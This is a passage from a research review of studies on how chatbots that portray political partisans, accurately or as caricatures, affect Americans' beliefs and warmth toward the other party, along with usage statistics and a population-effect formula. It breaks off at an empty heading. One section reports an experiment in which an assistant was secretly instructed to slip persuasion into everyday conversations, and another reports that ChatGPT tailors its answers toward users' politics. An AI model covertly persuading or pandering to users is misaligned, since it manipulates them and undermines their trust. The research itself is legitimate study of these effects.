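A more important limitation is that users may have seen little of the chatbots' exaggeration. The researchers classified the chatbots' messages and found that 46% contradicted a stereotype of the party, while only 1.5% confirmed one. In one conversation, a chatbot playing a Republican told a Democrat that protecting the environment matters but has to be balanced against jobs and growth, a much milder position than its questionnaire answers would suggest.

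The size of the belief change fits this. If every Democrat had adopted the chatbot's questionnaire position, their average error would have fallen from 1.68 to 0.64. It fell by about 60% of that amount, which implies a w of roughly 0.6. For Republicans, a rough calculation that allows for the spread of their guesses gives only about 0.25. Democrats may have trusted the chatbot more, or the chatbot speaking as a Republican may have been more moderate in conversation than its questionnaire position of 3.08. The study shows that a model can exaggerate a party's views on a questionnaire and still give people a more accurate picture of the party in conversation, but it can't show what happens when the conversation also exaggerates those views.

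### Feelings toward the other party, with control groups

The evidence on warmth is stronger. Lira Luttges and colleagues randomly assigned 679 Democrats to talk to a chatbot that played a Republican, to argue with a chatbot about whether cats or dogs are better, or to play the video game Space Invaders. After ten minutes, those who had talked to the "Republican" rated their warmth toward Republicans at 29.2 degrees on average, compared with 17.0 and 17.1 in the other two groups. Neither the novelty of chatting with an AI nor a pleasant break can explain this difference of about 12 degrees (d of almost 0.6).

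Another experiment measured 1,104 Democrats' feelings before and after a five-minute chat with a chatbot. The chatbot playing a Republican raised warmth by 9.75 degrees more than the one that argued about pets (d = 0.46). This effect was about as large as those of the best treatments in the megastudy.

The effect did not last: a week later, when 84% of the participants returned, the difference was down to 1.03 degrees, with a plausible range from 0.4 degrees colder to 2.5 degrees warmer. About 11% of the initial effect therefore remained. If it faded at a constant rate, it halved about every two days. At the top of the range, 25% would have remained, the same share that Holliday and colleagues found a week after other treatments.

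Some effect probably survived. Many participants rated Republicans close to 0, which makes averages in degrees less reliable. An analysis based on participants' rank order instead found that about 21% of the effect remained. When the researchers combined this follow-up with one from the Space Invaders experiment, they found a small remaining effect (d = 0.12), which was larger among the more extreme half of partisans (d = 0.26). They hadn't planned the combined analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

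The chatbot in the five-minute experiment played a very likable Republican. Its prompt, unlike an ordinary assistant's, instructed it to acknowledge what was reasonable in the other side's view, admit where its own side gets things wrong, emphasize shared values, and be warm and funny. These extra instructions can't be the whole explanation, because the ten-minute experiment used the much shorter persona prompt and still found a large effect.

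Participants' behavior changed as well. After a five-minute chat about immigration or pets, 1,069 Democrats and Republicans chose between talking to a real member of the other party for three minutes and writing about their own death for the same time, and then had to do what they chose. The conversation was the choice of 67% of those who had talked to an out-party chatbot, compared with 61% of the others. The effect was clear only among Republicans, although the difference between the parties could easily be due to chance.

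People also seem less reluctant to talk to a partisan chatbot than to a real partisan. In the remaining study, with 608 people, participants on average found three minutes with a human from the other party as unpleasant as 9.7 minutes of thinking about death, compared with 5.1 minutes for a chatbot. Most of this gap comes from a small number of people who strongly dreaded talking to a human, since the medians were much closer, at 3.4 minutes for a human and 3.0 for a chatbot. But some people who would never discuss politics with a real opponent may be willing to ask an AI what opponents think. An assistant's portrayal would matter most to them, because they have few real conversations to compare it with.

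### Whether more accurate beliefs caused the warmth

The researchers think the chatbots worked mainly by giving people information. These chatbots differed most from the ones that discussed pets in how much they contradicted stereotypes, and less in how friendly or empathetic they were. In the ten-minute experiment, the pet chatbot was rated more empathetic. All of these ratings came from another language model, GPT-5.4-mini.

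In the study that measured beliefs, Democrats whose guesses improved more also tended to warm more toward Republicans (a correlation of 0.22). Republicans also became warmer toward Democrats, but this was unrelated to how much their guesses improved (a correlation of −0.01). Something other than a more accurate picture of Democrats' environmental views must have warmed them, perhaps the experience of a civil conversation.

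If a chatbot's manner can make people feel warmer toward a party without correcting their beliefs about it, an assistant that exaggerates the party's beliefs in a friendly way might leave people's feelings unchanged or even improve them.

### Partisans who fit expectations and partisans who break them

Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, varied a chatbot's party and its opinions independently. In September 2025, 1,983 American partisans chose a political issue and described their position on it. They then talked to a GPT-4.1 chatbot that spoke as a member of their own party or the other party, and that either agreed or disagreed with them. For example, a Democrat who opposed tariffs might talk to a chatbot speaking as a Republican who also opposed them.

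The table shows the change in affective polarization, in degrees, relative to people whose chatbot belonged to their own party and agreed with them. Negative numbers mean less polarization.

| Chatbot | Right after the chat | At least a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagreed | −3.1 | −0.6 |
| Other party, agreed | −5.3 | −1.2 |
| Other party, disagreed | −3.0 | −1.7 |

Some chatbots broke expectations by speaking for the user's party but disagreeing with the user, or by speaking for another party but agreeing. They reduced affective polarization by 2.7 degrees more on average than chatbots that confirmed expectations. Kim and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison. Every difference in the last column could be due to chance.

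The gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other party can shrink without hostility falling. When a chatbot from the user's own party disagreed with them, the gap shrank mainly because people felt less warmly toward their own party. Only the chatbot from the other party that agreed with the user clearly reduced coldness toward that party, by 4.3 degrees.

The results fit the updating formula reasonably well. Before the conversation, participants thought the other party was about 55 points away from them on their chosen issue, on a scale from 0 to 100. Talking to an artificial out-partisan who agreed with them, and so was roughly 0 points away, reduced that perceived distance by 11.3 points. This puts w at about 0.2, meaning that participants moved their view of the entire party a fifth of the way toward a single artificial member. Participants already expected out-partisans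 to disagree with them, so the formula predicts little change after talking to one who did.

Of these chatbots, the disagreeing out-partisan came closest to a stereotype, and it didn't make people colder toward the other party. In the main comparison, it seemed to make them 2.3 degrees warmer. But about 37% of the people who talked to it reported that it mostly agreed with them, probably because its instructions kept it civil. Among those who noticed that it disagreed, it had no clear effect on warmth or on how far away the other party seemed. That result is less reliable than the main one, because people who noticed may differ from people who didn't. The chatbot also merely disagreed, and didn't claim that its party held unusually extreme views.

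### Warmth can come from an inaccurate portrayal

Kim and colleagues didn't compare their chatbots with surveys of real partisans. If most Republicans support a policy that a Democratic user opposes, a Republican chatbot that also opposes it is unrepresentative. The user would feel warmer toward Republicans but might have a less accurate belief about them. A company could reduce hostility by having its assistant make partisans sound more moderate than they are, but this would misinform its users.

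Users seem to notice when a chatbot portrays a party in an unusual way. Participants rated chatbots that broke expectations as less accurate representatives of the parties they spoke for. They also found these conversations less satisfying, and afterward they trusted AI less than people whose own party's chatbot had agreed with them. A caricature has an advantage here because it fits what many users already believe.

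People can also accept that an individual is real but treat them as an exception. In *GroupEnvoy* (2026), participants in Japan talked to a chatbot that spoke for Chinese students living there. The participants saw these students as a self-selected group, different from other Chinese people. A Democrat could likewise dismiss an agreeable Republican as an exception, but would have less reason to dismiss a stereotypical one.

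Changes in beliefs may last longer than changes in feelings. At least a month after talking to a chatbot that spoke for the other party and agreed with them, participants still saw that party as 4.6 points closer to their own position than the comparison group did. That was about 40% of the original change, while only 11% of the added warmth remained. The difference in beliefs was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the number of tests. The evidence was stronger for one other lasting change in beliefs. People whose own party's chatbot had disagreed with them still saw their party as 3.9 points further from their own position, down from 5.4. If beliefs generally last longer than feelings, repeated caricatures could gradually distort users' picture of a party even though each conversation's effect on dislike soon fades.

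### Conversational style

The clearest sign that a chatbot can make people colder toward those they disagree with involves the chatbot's manner. *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) reports two experiments in which 1,035 Americans talked to versions of GPT-4o-mini. Most of the chatbots argued against whichever of four political views the participant held most strongly, such as a view on gun regulation. One version was blunt and unreceptive, while another acknowledged the participant's points, hedged its claims and asked questions. A control group chatted about firefighters. None of the chatbots belonged to a party, and the feeling thermometer measured warmth toward people who disagree with the participant on that issue.

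People who talked to the good listener became warmer toward such opponents than the control group, who chatted about firefighters (d = 0.23). The difference between the good listener and the blunt chatbot was larger (d = 0.55), which implies that the blunt chatbot left people about 0.3 SD colder than the firefighter chat did. In the first experiment, a third version that was receptive but asked no questions had about the same effect as the firefighter chat and left people much warmer than the blunt version did.

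These figures use the SD of people's changes in rating, which is smaller than the SD of the ratings themselves. The SD of changes was about 12 degrees in the before-and-after study by Lira Luttges and colleagues. If it was similar here, the blunt chatbot made people roughly 4 degrees colder than the control group. But when participants rated opponents on traits such as "selfish" and "intelligent," the blunt chatbot did no worse than the control group, and the good listener had the same advantage over both (d = 0.31). Hruschka and Appel conclude that unreceptive chatbots could fuel polarization compared with a neutral chat. One thermometer question is limited support for that, though it is a reason to take tone seriously.

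Both styles made participants' own opinions less extreme, and to almost exactly the same degree, even though they affected thermometer ratings so differently.

People's opinions can also change with little effect on their feelings toward those who disagree. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports an experiment with 811 Americans in which a chatbot argued for keeping US support for Ukraine at its current level, which Walter treated as the middle position. A comparison chatbot reassured people about the views they already had. The first chatbot made opinions more moderate, and the change was still there a month later, but feelings toward people with very different opinions hardly changed. This may be because the chatbot argued about a policy and didn't set out to portray the people on the other side.

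### A trial that would test exaggeration directly

None of these experiments randomly assigned some people to an accurate AI portrayal of a party and others to an exaggerated one. *Synthetic Contact* had exaggerating chatbots but no accurate ones to compare them with. Kim and colleagues varied whether the chatbot agreed with the user, not whether it was accurate. *Who is the Party?* comes closest because it included both stereotypical and atypical supporters of the opposing party, but it involved no AI.

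A better trial would begin with a survey of each party's supporters on several issues. One group of participants would then talk to a chatbot instructed to match the survey results, and a second group to a chatbot instructed to portray the parties as twice as far apart as the survey found. Both groups' conversations would have the same length, topics and tone. A third group would chat about something unrelated to politics.

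Comparing the exaggerated portrayal with the unrelated chat would show whether exaggeration makes people more hostile. Comparing it with the accurate portrayal would show how much a company could reduce hostility by correcting its assistant. The second difference could be large even if the first were zero, because an accurate portrayal might reduce hostility while an exaggerated one had no effect.

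Researchers would have to vary tone separately from exaggeration. They could test friendly and contemptuous versions of both portrayals to see whether people react to what partisans supposedly believe or to how they supposedly talk. Hruschka and Appel's results suggest that tone could matter more. If the exaggerated chatbot were also ruder, researchers couldn't separate the effect of exaggeration from the effect of tone.

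The researchers would also need to record each participant's beliefs before the conversation, because the same portrayal could help some users and mislead others, and an overall average could hide the difference. The experiment should include some issues that most people are already roughly right about. Participants should rate ordinary supporters separately from the party, since a caricature of voters might not change how people rate politicians.

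Researchers could use transcripts to check whether users saw the intended portrayal, which is doubtful in the study of environmental views, and whether that portrayal changed during the conversation. The *GroupEnvoy* chatbot drew on individual students' details at first, but increasingly spoke for the group. A partisan chatbot that did the same would make the party seem more uniform as the conversation went on, even if it still represented the party's average position accurately.

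At least one version of the chatbot should be an ordinary assistant that describes the parties without speaking for either. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment with 2,144 people, found that a chatbot was less persuasive when users first read a warning that it leaned toward the other party. Users may also discount a chatbot that openly speaks for that party. They might give more weight to an assistant they consider neutral, in which case experiments with partisan chatbots would underestimate its influence.

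Measuring how long the effect lasts raises an ethical problem, because researchers would have to wait until the follow-up to correct some participants' false picture of the other party. A week's delay might be acceptable for exaggerated policy views, but it would be harder to justify for false claims that the other side supports violence.

The trial would be large but feasible. With a standard deviation of 20 degrees, it would need about 1,570 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-degree difference. In the five-minute experiment on environmental policy, ratings before and after the chat had a correlation of 0.71. With a similar correlation, measuring feelings beforehand and adjusting for them would halve the number needed, to about 780 per group. With the same adjustment, detecting a 1-degree difference would take about 3,100 people per group, or 9,300 for the three basic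 groups, which is less than a third of the number in the megastudy.

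## Field experiments and records of ordinary use

People in the chatbot experiments discussed politics because researchers asked them to. In ordinary use, people choose their own subjects, and a caricature can affect only those who see it. Records from 2026 suggest that most people seldom discuss public affairs with an assistant. In an eight-week field experiment, a chatbot that slipped political arguments into everyday conversations barely changed people's opinions. The evidence from social media is more worrying, because seeing extra hostile posts for a week made users of X feel about 2.5 degrees colder toward the other party.

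### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own AI assistant and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of getting people used to it, they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks:

- For one group, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was to do so only when the conversation offered a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or savings.
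- A control group used the same assistant without those instructions.
- A third group also used the ordinary assistant, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 SD toward the side the assistant argued for. One open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. On a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert argument produced a shift of 1 percentage point and the open conversation a shift of 21. The covert effect is barely statistically significant, with a plausible range of 0 to 0.069 SD. Weekly surveys during the experiment detected no effect at any point and no sign of one building up.

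After five weeks, the assistant had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end of the experiment. An ordinary assistant lacks this help and two other advantages the researchers had. They chose basic income partly because it comes up naturally in talk about work and money, and they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week.

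But even people who encountered the argument hardly changed their minds. Their average response can be estimated by dividing the effect across the whole group by the extra share of people the argument reached:

effect on those reached = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

The 0.51 is the difference between the groups in the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side. The calculation assumes that the hidden instructions affected no one else. An effect of 0.07 SD is still only a fifth of the effect of one open conversation.

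The effect on people's opinions was also no larger when the assistant had more opportunities to persuade them. Velez and colleagues took each person's conversations from before the experiment, reran them with the hidden instructions and counted how often the assistant would have argued about basic income. The third of people with the most such openings later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest. Because the groups differed by only about one conversation per person, we can infer little about the effect of dozens of conversations.

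The most likely explanation is that the mentions were too short. The sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 words in the open one. The effect may also have faded quickly. It was 0.099 SD among people who had an opening for the argument within a day of the final survey and 0.059 SD among those who had one within a week. However, the researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, and people who happened to discuss money just before a survey may differ from everyone else.

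### How a caricature differs from covert argument

The experiment measured an opinion about a policy, not dislike of a party, so it can't show directly whether caricatures increase hostility. Opinions can change while feelings hardly do, as in Walter's experiment on aid to Ukraine.

A caricature might have even less effect than the covert argument did. It can be just as brief, perhaps a single sentence, in an answer about something else, on what Democrats want. Feelings about the parties are also more settled than opinions about basic income, which Velez and colleagues chose because few Americans have firm views on it. They expect smaller effects on more polarized issues. They also point out that the people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, whose attitudes are the hardest to change. In Ahler and Sood's data, people who follow politics closely were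 the least accurate about who supports each party, so a caricature may add little to what these users already believe.

However, the covert assistant had to wait for an opening and then change the subject slightly, whereas a caricature can be part of the answer to a question the user has just asked. A side experiment by Velez and colleagues comes closer to this situation. In the third week, before the main experiment began, they paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which presented it favorably to some and weighed the pros and cons for others. The favorable version moved opinions by 0.168 SD, about five times the effect of the covert arguments. Three weeks later, the difference was still 0.101 SD, or 60% of its original size. The megastudy's effects on animosity faded faster, with about a third remaining after two weeks, but changes in opinions about social media may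 simply last longer than changes in feelings about a party.

Users are also less likely to notice a caricature than covert persuasion. People in the covert group rated the assistant as slightly more biased (by about 0.12 SD) and slightly more intent on persuading them (by about 0.13 SD), and they were a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. This happened even though the assistant had instructions to raise basic income no more than once per conversation. A sentence about what Republicans believe looks like information and makes no recommendation. It also tends to fit what a Democrat already thinks, while the covert assistant always argued against the user's own view.

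Few users would catch the exaggeration by checking. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a project that collects ChatGPT conversations from a panel of American volunteers, reports that users asked for evidence in only 0.22% of political conversations and cited a source of their own in 0.36%. In 80% of disputes over an answer, the user asserted an existing view instead of looking for evidence. Only 19% of political conversations contained any reaction to an answer, so a lack of objection doesn't show that the user agreed.

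The 0.034 SD result is therefore a reasonable guide to the effect of passing remarks about a party, but a poor guide to the effect of an assistant's answer when someone asks why the other side thinks as it does. The side experiment suggests that the effect of such answers could be several times larger. How much this matters depends on how often people ask such questions.

### How often people discuss politics with chatbots

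Estimates of the political share of chatbot conversations range from about 0.5% to 10%, mainly because researchers define politics differently and look at different dates. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* uses April and May 2026 data that Anthropic released about its assistant. "Politics and public record" ranked 66th of 189 topics in the United States, tied with home furnishing.

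Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week in late September. The company counted elections and voting separately from a much broader category that included public policy, social issues and help with government services. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) has figures for Election Day. Rutgers University analyzed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations. Zu's *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used 4.3 million conversations from three public collections, mostly of ChatGPT.

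| Conversations | What counted as political | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, US, April–May 2026 | Politics and public record | about 0.5% |
| Claude, US, late September 2026 | Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Claude, US, late September 2026 | Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| Claude, US, Election Day 2026 | Elections or voting | over 5% |
| Claude, US, Election Day 2026 | Politics, broadly defined | about 10% |
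| ChatGPT, US panel, July 2025–June 2026 | Politics, government or law | 7.8% |
| Public collections, several countries, 2023–2025 | Public power or the business of governing | 3.9% |

The two figures near 0.5% come from different categories, and the broad count for September is eleven times the narrow count for the same week. None of the collections is a random sample of people who use AI. Claude's users may differ from ChatGPT's, the Rutgers panel consists of volunteers, and many of Zu's conversations come from people who got free use of a service by agreeing that researchers could publish what they wrote.

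In much of this use, an assistant has little reason to describe a party's supporters. In the Rutgers data, 53% of political conversations were about the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation, and 43% were about society at large. Free Systems found that nearly half of political requests to Claude led to an explanation and only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation. Requests for help deciding how to vote made up about 0.01% of conversations in Anthropic's September sample.

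These shares amount to very few conversations per person. If the Rutgers analysis included everything its 65,689 adults shared, they averaged about 52 conversations each over the year. About four of those would have been political in the broad sense, and fewer than two would have been about society at large. But 53% of people had no political conversations, so the other 47% would have averaged eight or nine, including three or four about society at large.

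Specific issues come up even less often. On the assistant that Velez and colleagues built, 0.3% of conversations were about immigration and 0.04% about abortion. Someone who had ten conversations a week would discuss immigration about once every eight months and abortion about once every five years.

People discuss politics with AI assistants more around elections. Free Systems compared eight states that held primaries in May 2026 with 22 that held them later, and estimated that a primary increased the political share of conversations by about 20%. The share rose far more on Election Day in November. Elections can also change how people write about politics. Zu compared American conversations just before and just after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential race. Politics didn't come up much more often, but users' political messages became more opinionated, emotional and extreme.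 Messages from other countries didn't change in this way. If users ask about the other party mainly when they are angry with it, assistants could produce much of a year's exaggerated descriptions of partisans in the few days around an election.

Surveys differ widely on how many American adults have used AI for election information. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by the Algorithms+Elections Project, cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 8% had done so and another, for the Carter Center and the NCoC, a civic group, in which 40% had. The project attributes the difference to how pollsters ask the question.

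Records of what people do online point toward the lower estimates. The Shorenstein Center's *Where People Saw Voting Information for the 2026 Elections* (2026) tracked the desktop browsing of 2,462 adults for nine weeks before the midterms. Three quarters of them visited an AI service, but only 5% came across terms about how and where to vote there, compared with 47% on social media. The tracking missed phones and apps, and it counted AI summaries in search results as search. Counting the summaries this way could leave out a lot of AI exposure, since 65% of Americans say they see them at least sometimes. Someone who never opens a chatbot could still read an AI-written sentence about what Republicans think in their search results.

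### Why nobody has counted descriptions of partisans

These figures all describe subjects that users raised or pages they visited, not how often an assistant described a party's supporters or exaggerated their views.

Part of the reason is that researchers have mostly studied users' messages, while caricatures appear in the AI's replies. Zu classified only users' messages, because the paper is about what people want from AI. Rutgers University had a language model name each conversation's main subject from the user's messages alone. Suppose two people ask why a budget bill failed. One gets an answer about Senate procedure, and the other gets an answer about what "Republicans" and "Democrats" want. The two conversations would look the same in both datasets.

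Zu also excluded fictional and role-play politics. That makes sense for a study of civic life, but it leaves out the kind of conversation where the evidence of exaggeration is strongest.

Subject labels also don't show how often assistants describe partisans. Most conversations about taxes or benefits never mention either party's voters, so the number of conversations that describe partisans could be far below the number labeled political. An assistant can also describe partisans in a conversation that nobody would label political, such as when a user wants help with a wedding toast for two families who vote differently, or a joke about a liberal neighbor.

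Privacy limits what outsiders can learn from records of ordinary use. The data that Free Systems used contain only totals by topic, month and state, and Anthropic withholds any total small enough to risk identifying someone. Researchers can learn how many conversations were about politics, but they can't read the assistant's replies.

The Algorithms+Elections Project, based at Princeton, got around this by asking users directly. In the last four days before the midterms, 160 people in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension that sent the same political questions to their own ChatGPT accounts. The extension sent each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two other language models then rated how far each answer favored one party, on a scale from −3 to +3, with no information about which answers had used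 memory.

ChatGPT's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so the researchers subtracted the usual difference between two answers given with the same setting. With memory on, the remaining shift toward the user's own party was small, averaging 0.10 SD, and only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote recommended a candidate outright. The slant came from what the answers emphasized, and their tone and sources did not change substantially. Individual answers could change much more than the average. One Democrat in Michigan, who cared most about protecting democracy, got a neutral answer with memory off and a recommendation to vote for the Democrat with memory on.

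These results are preliminary, but they come from real accounts, whereas *AI Pandering* used language models to simulate users. They suggest that ChatGPT adjusts its answers to people's politics only slightly. But the raters looked for answers that favored one side, so an answer that exaggerated both parties equally would score 0.

### Hostile posts in social media feeds

The best field evidence that repeated exposure can change feelings about a party comes from an experiment on X. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,256 Democrats and Republicans, recruited during the 2024 election campaign, installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. *Science* published the research in 2025.

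A language model scored each political post on eight features, including hostility toward the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of the eight counted as hostile. Before the researchers changed anything, these posts made up about 11% of what participants saw, or roughly 17 a day.

After three days of normal use, the researchers ran two experiments side by side for a week. In one, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for half of the participants, which cut their exposure by 91%. In the other, it added an average of about 11 hostile posts a day that matched the participant's own politics, which raised exposure by 23%. The day after the experiments ended, everyone rated people from the opposing party on the feeling thermometer.

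| Change to the feed | Effect on warmth toward the out-party (degrees) | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Far fewer hostile posts | +2.1 | +0.2 to +4.1 |
| More hostile posts | −2.5 | −4.8 to −0.2 |

Both ranges nearly reach zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence. Together they are more convincing because the effects go in opposite directions, as expected, and short surveys inside the feed showed the same pattern. Most participants (74%) noticed no change to their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

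With a standard deviation of 20 degrees, a drop of 2.5 degrees is an effect size (d) of about 0.12. That is more than three times the effect of eight weeks of covert argument about basic income, even though feelings toward a party should be harder to change than views on a policy.

The feed experiments also help assess whether exaggeration does less harm than correction does good. Increasing hostility in the feed by 23% changed feelings about as much as cutting it by 91%. The ranges are too wide to show that people are more sensitive to added hostility than to its removal, but there is no sign that their feelings were already so negative that they couldn't get worse.

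Still, the added posts weren't much like an assistant's description of a party, which is usually civil. They came from people on the participant's own side, and they attacked the other party or rejected working with it. Such contempt from allies could lower warmth without changing any belief about what opponents think. In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that posts expressing partisan animosity, opposition to cooperation or a biased reading of facts predicted colder feelings. Overstated policy positions weren't among the eight features.

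The amount of exposure differs even more. About eleven extra posts a day comes to 76 in a week, although participants may not have scrolled to all of them. The average person in the Rutgers panel had perhaps two conversations about public affairs in a year. A conversation takes longer to read than a post and responds to the reader, so one may have as much effect as several posts, but it would need as much effect as a great many for ordinary chatbot use to match a week on X.

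How long the effect lasts is unknown, because the final survey came one day after the experiment. Participants reported more anger and sadness while scrolling through the altered feed, but not in the survey afterward.

### Why the 2020 experiments found so little

Large experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election seem to contradict this. In one, researchers changed how much people saw from sources on their own political side. In another, they replaced the platform's ranking with a feed that put the newest posts first. According to Piccardi and colleagues, neither experiment produced evidence of an effect on polarization or political attitudes.

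Piccardi and colleagues argue that those changes were too diffuse. Changing which sources people see, or showing posts in chronological order, doesn't necessarily change how much hostility they read, because any source can post a calm explanation or a furious attack. On X, the researchers moved only the hostile posts.

The platforms may also have mattered. About 32% of the posts that participants saw on X were about politics or social issues, partly because the researchers had excluded people whose feeds contained very little of either. Facebook executives used to say that politics made up about 6% of what their users saw, according to Free Systems. Rearranging a feed has less potential to produce a political effect when little of the feed is political.

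On that measure, AI assistants are more like Facebook than X, since Anthropic's broad count of political conversations was also about 6% before the midterms. The 2020 results would then suggest that small changes in how an assistant handles politics in general will rarely have a noticeable effect on how people feel about the parties. The X results suggest that repeated contempt might have one if users saw enough of it.

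The 2020 experiments changed what people saw on two of the world's largest platforms and found no detectable effect on how they felt about the other party. Content that millions of people see every day therefore doesn't necessarily affect those feelings.

### ChatGPT-written comments on Reddit

People who never ask a chatbot about politics may still read chatbot-written text that others post online. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) looked for effects of such text in r/politics, the largest political forum on Reddit. They collected about 6.9 million posts and comments from the three months before and after ChatGPT's launch on November 30, 2022, and from the same months a year earlier for comparison.

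They report that ideological division grew after the launch. Liberal-leaning users wrote more liberal comments and conservative-leaning users more conservative ones, by enough to move a typical comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. Hostility fell over the same period, with average toxicity dropping by about the distance from the middle of the range to the 25th percentile.

Wang and colleagues attribute the growing division to ChatGPT's tendency to agree. Comments that a detector classified as written by ChatGPT were more likely than human ones to support the position of the post they answered. Most of the change came from people who had previously commented little and whose writing now showed signs of AI help. If that is right, ChatGPT made arguments within each camp more one-sided and more polite.

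There is reason to doubt the first half of this result. Wang and colleagues measured each comment's politics by comparing its vocabulary with speeches in Congress, on a scale where higher numbers are more conservative. They then subtracted the change in the comparison year from the change in the year of the launch. Their published estimates imply the following changes from before November 30 to after it:

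| | Comparison year (2021–22) | Year of ChatGPT's launch (2022–23) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal-leaning users | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0030 |
| Conservative-leaning users | −0.0029 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 |

Neither group's comments changed much when ChatGPT arrived. Nearly all of the reported effect comes from the year before, when both groups moved toward the center.

The way the researchers sorted users may have caused that movement. They labeled people liberal-leaning or conservative-leaning by their comments from June to December 1, 2021, a window that contains the whole "before" period of the comparison year. People who look unusually partisan in one period tend to look more moderate in the next, because part of what made them stand out was chance. That alone would shift both groups toward the center after December 1, 2021, and subtracting that shift would then create apparent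 polarization exactly a year later. The researchers found no polarization when they tested other launch dates for ChatGPT, but this problem would produce a false effect specifically at the real launch date.

The measure of ideology relies on congressional vocabulary, which may not be a good guide to the politics of a Reddit comment. It assigned about 1.6 times as many comments to conservative-leaning users as to liberal-leaning ones, which is surprising for a forum with a reputation for leaning left.

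The sorting problem doesn't affect the fall in hostility, because the researchers didn't sort people by how hostile they were. The fall is also consistent with the experiments in which polite chatbots made people warmer toward the other party. But the midterm elections took place three weeks before ChatGPT's launch, and hostility may have fallen because they were over. The comparison with the previous year removes only ordinary seasonal changes. The researchers also measured how people wrote rather than how they felt, and a furious commenter who asks ChatGPT to draft a reply may post something courteous while disliking the other party as much as before.

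## How large the effect on a population could be

Nobody has measured how much caricatures from AI assistants change the feelings of a whole population, but a short formula shows what the size of the effect depends on. With mid-range inputs, Americans' average warmth toward the opposing party would fall by about 0.01 points on the 100-point feeling thermometer. For it to fall by a full point, people would have to talk about politics with assistants far more than they do now. These estimates are illustrative, because the most important inputs are partly guesses.

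### A formula for the long-run shift

Call a conversation relevant if the assistant gives the user a caricature of the out-party's supporters. Let x be the immediate fall in warmth after one relevant conversation, f the number of such conversations a week, and r the weekly retention, the share of an effect still present a week later. Each week, users keep part of the previous shift and add to it:

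this week's shift = r × last week's shift + f·x

The shift stops growing when users lose as much each week as they add:

long-run shift = f·x ÷ (1 − r)

Multiplying this by the share of people exposed gives the average for the population.

Suppose each conversation lowers warmth by 1 point (x = 1), a user has one every ten weeks (f = 0.1) and a fifth of the effect remains after each week (r = 0.2). Averaged over time, the long-run shift is 0.1 × 1 ÷ 0.8 = 0.125 points per exposed user. The user is 1 point colder right after the conversation, 0.2 points colder a week later, 0.04 points colder after two weeks, and almost back at the starting point for most of the ten weeks.

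Even 0.125 is a high estimate, because the formula counts each week's effect at its peak. If the effect fades steadily, a survey on a random day would find an effect about half as large.

### Low, middle and high cases

| | Low | Middle | High | Where the input comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth lost per conversation (x) | 0.25 | 1 | 3 | Inferred from treatments that reduced dislike |
| Relevant conversations a week (f) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.5 | Political use measured, share with a caricature assumed |
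| Weekly retention (r) | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.57 | Measured or inferred, for treatments that reduced dislike |
| Share of adults exposed | 8% | 25% | 50% | Chatbot use measured, exposure to caricatures assumed |
| **Shift per exposed user (points)** | 0.003 | 0.04 | 3.5 | |
| **Shift across all adults (points)** | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 1.7 | |

Based on the earlier estimates from the megastudy, x is about 1 point for exaggerating policy views and at most 3 points for making out-partisans seem undemocratic. The true value could also be zero.

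The middle case for f is based on the Rutgers panel, where people who discussed politics at all had three or four conversations a year about society at large, and on the assumption that about half of these contained a caricature. In the high case, someone has ten conversations a week, of which 5.75% are political (the broad share that Anthropic reported for September), and nearly all of the political ones contain a caricature. That is a high rate, given that the assistant that Velez and colleagues instructed to look for openings to discuss basic income mentioned it only about 0.3 times a week per person.

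The share of people exposed is also uncertain. The low case uses the 8% of American adults who told the Pew Research Center that they were getting election information from chatbots. Van Green reports in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) that about half of adults use chatbots for any purpose. The middle case assumes that half of these users discuss politics with a chatbot, roughly as in the Rutgers panel.

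*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* equates a change of 4.3 points with eight years of the national trend in partisan animosity. By that standard, the middle case equals about one week of the trend and the high case about three years. The high case is very unlikely because it requires every input to take its highest value at once.

### What a one-point shift would require

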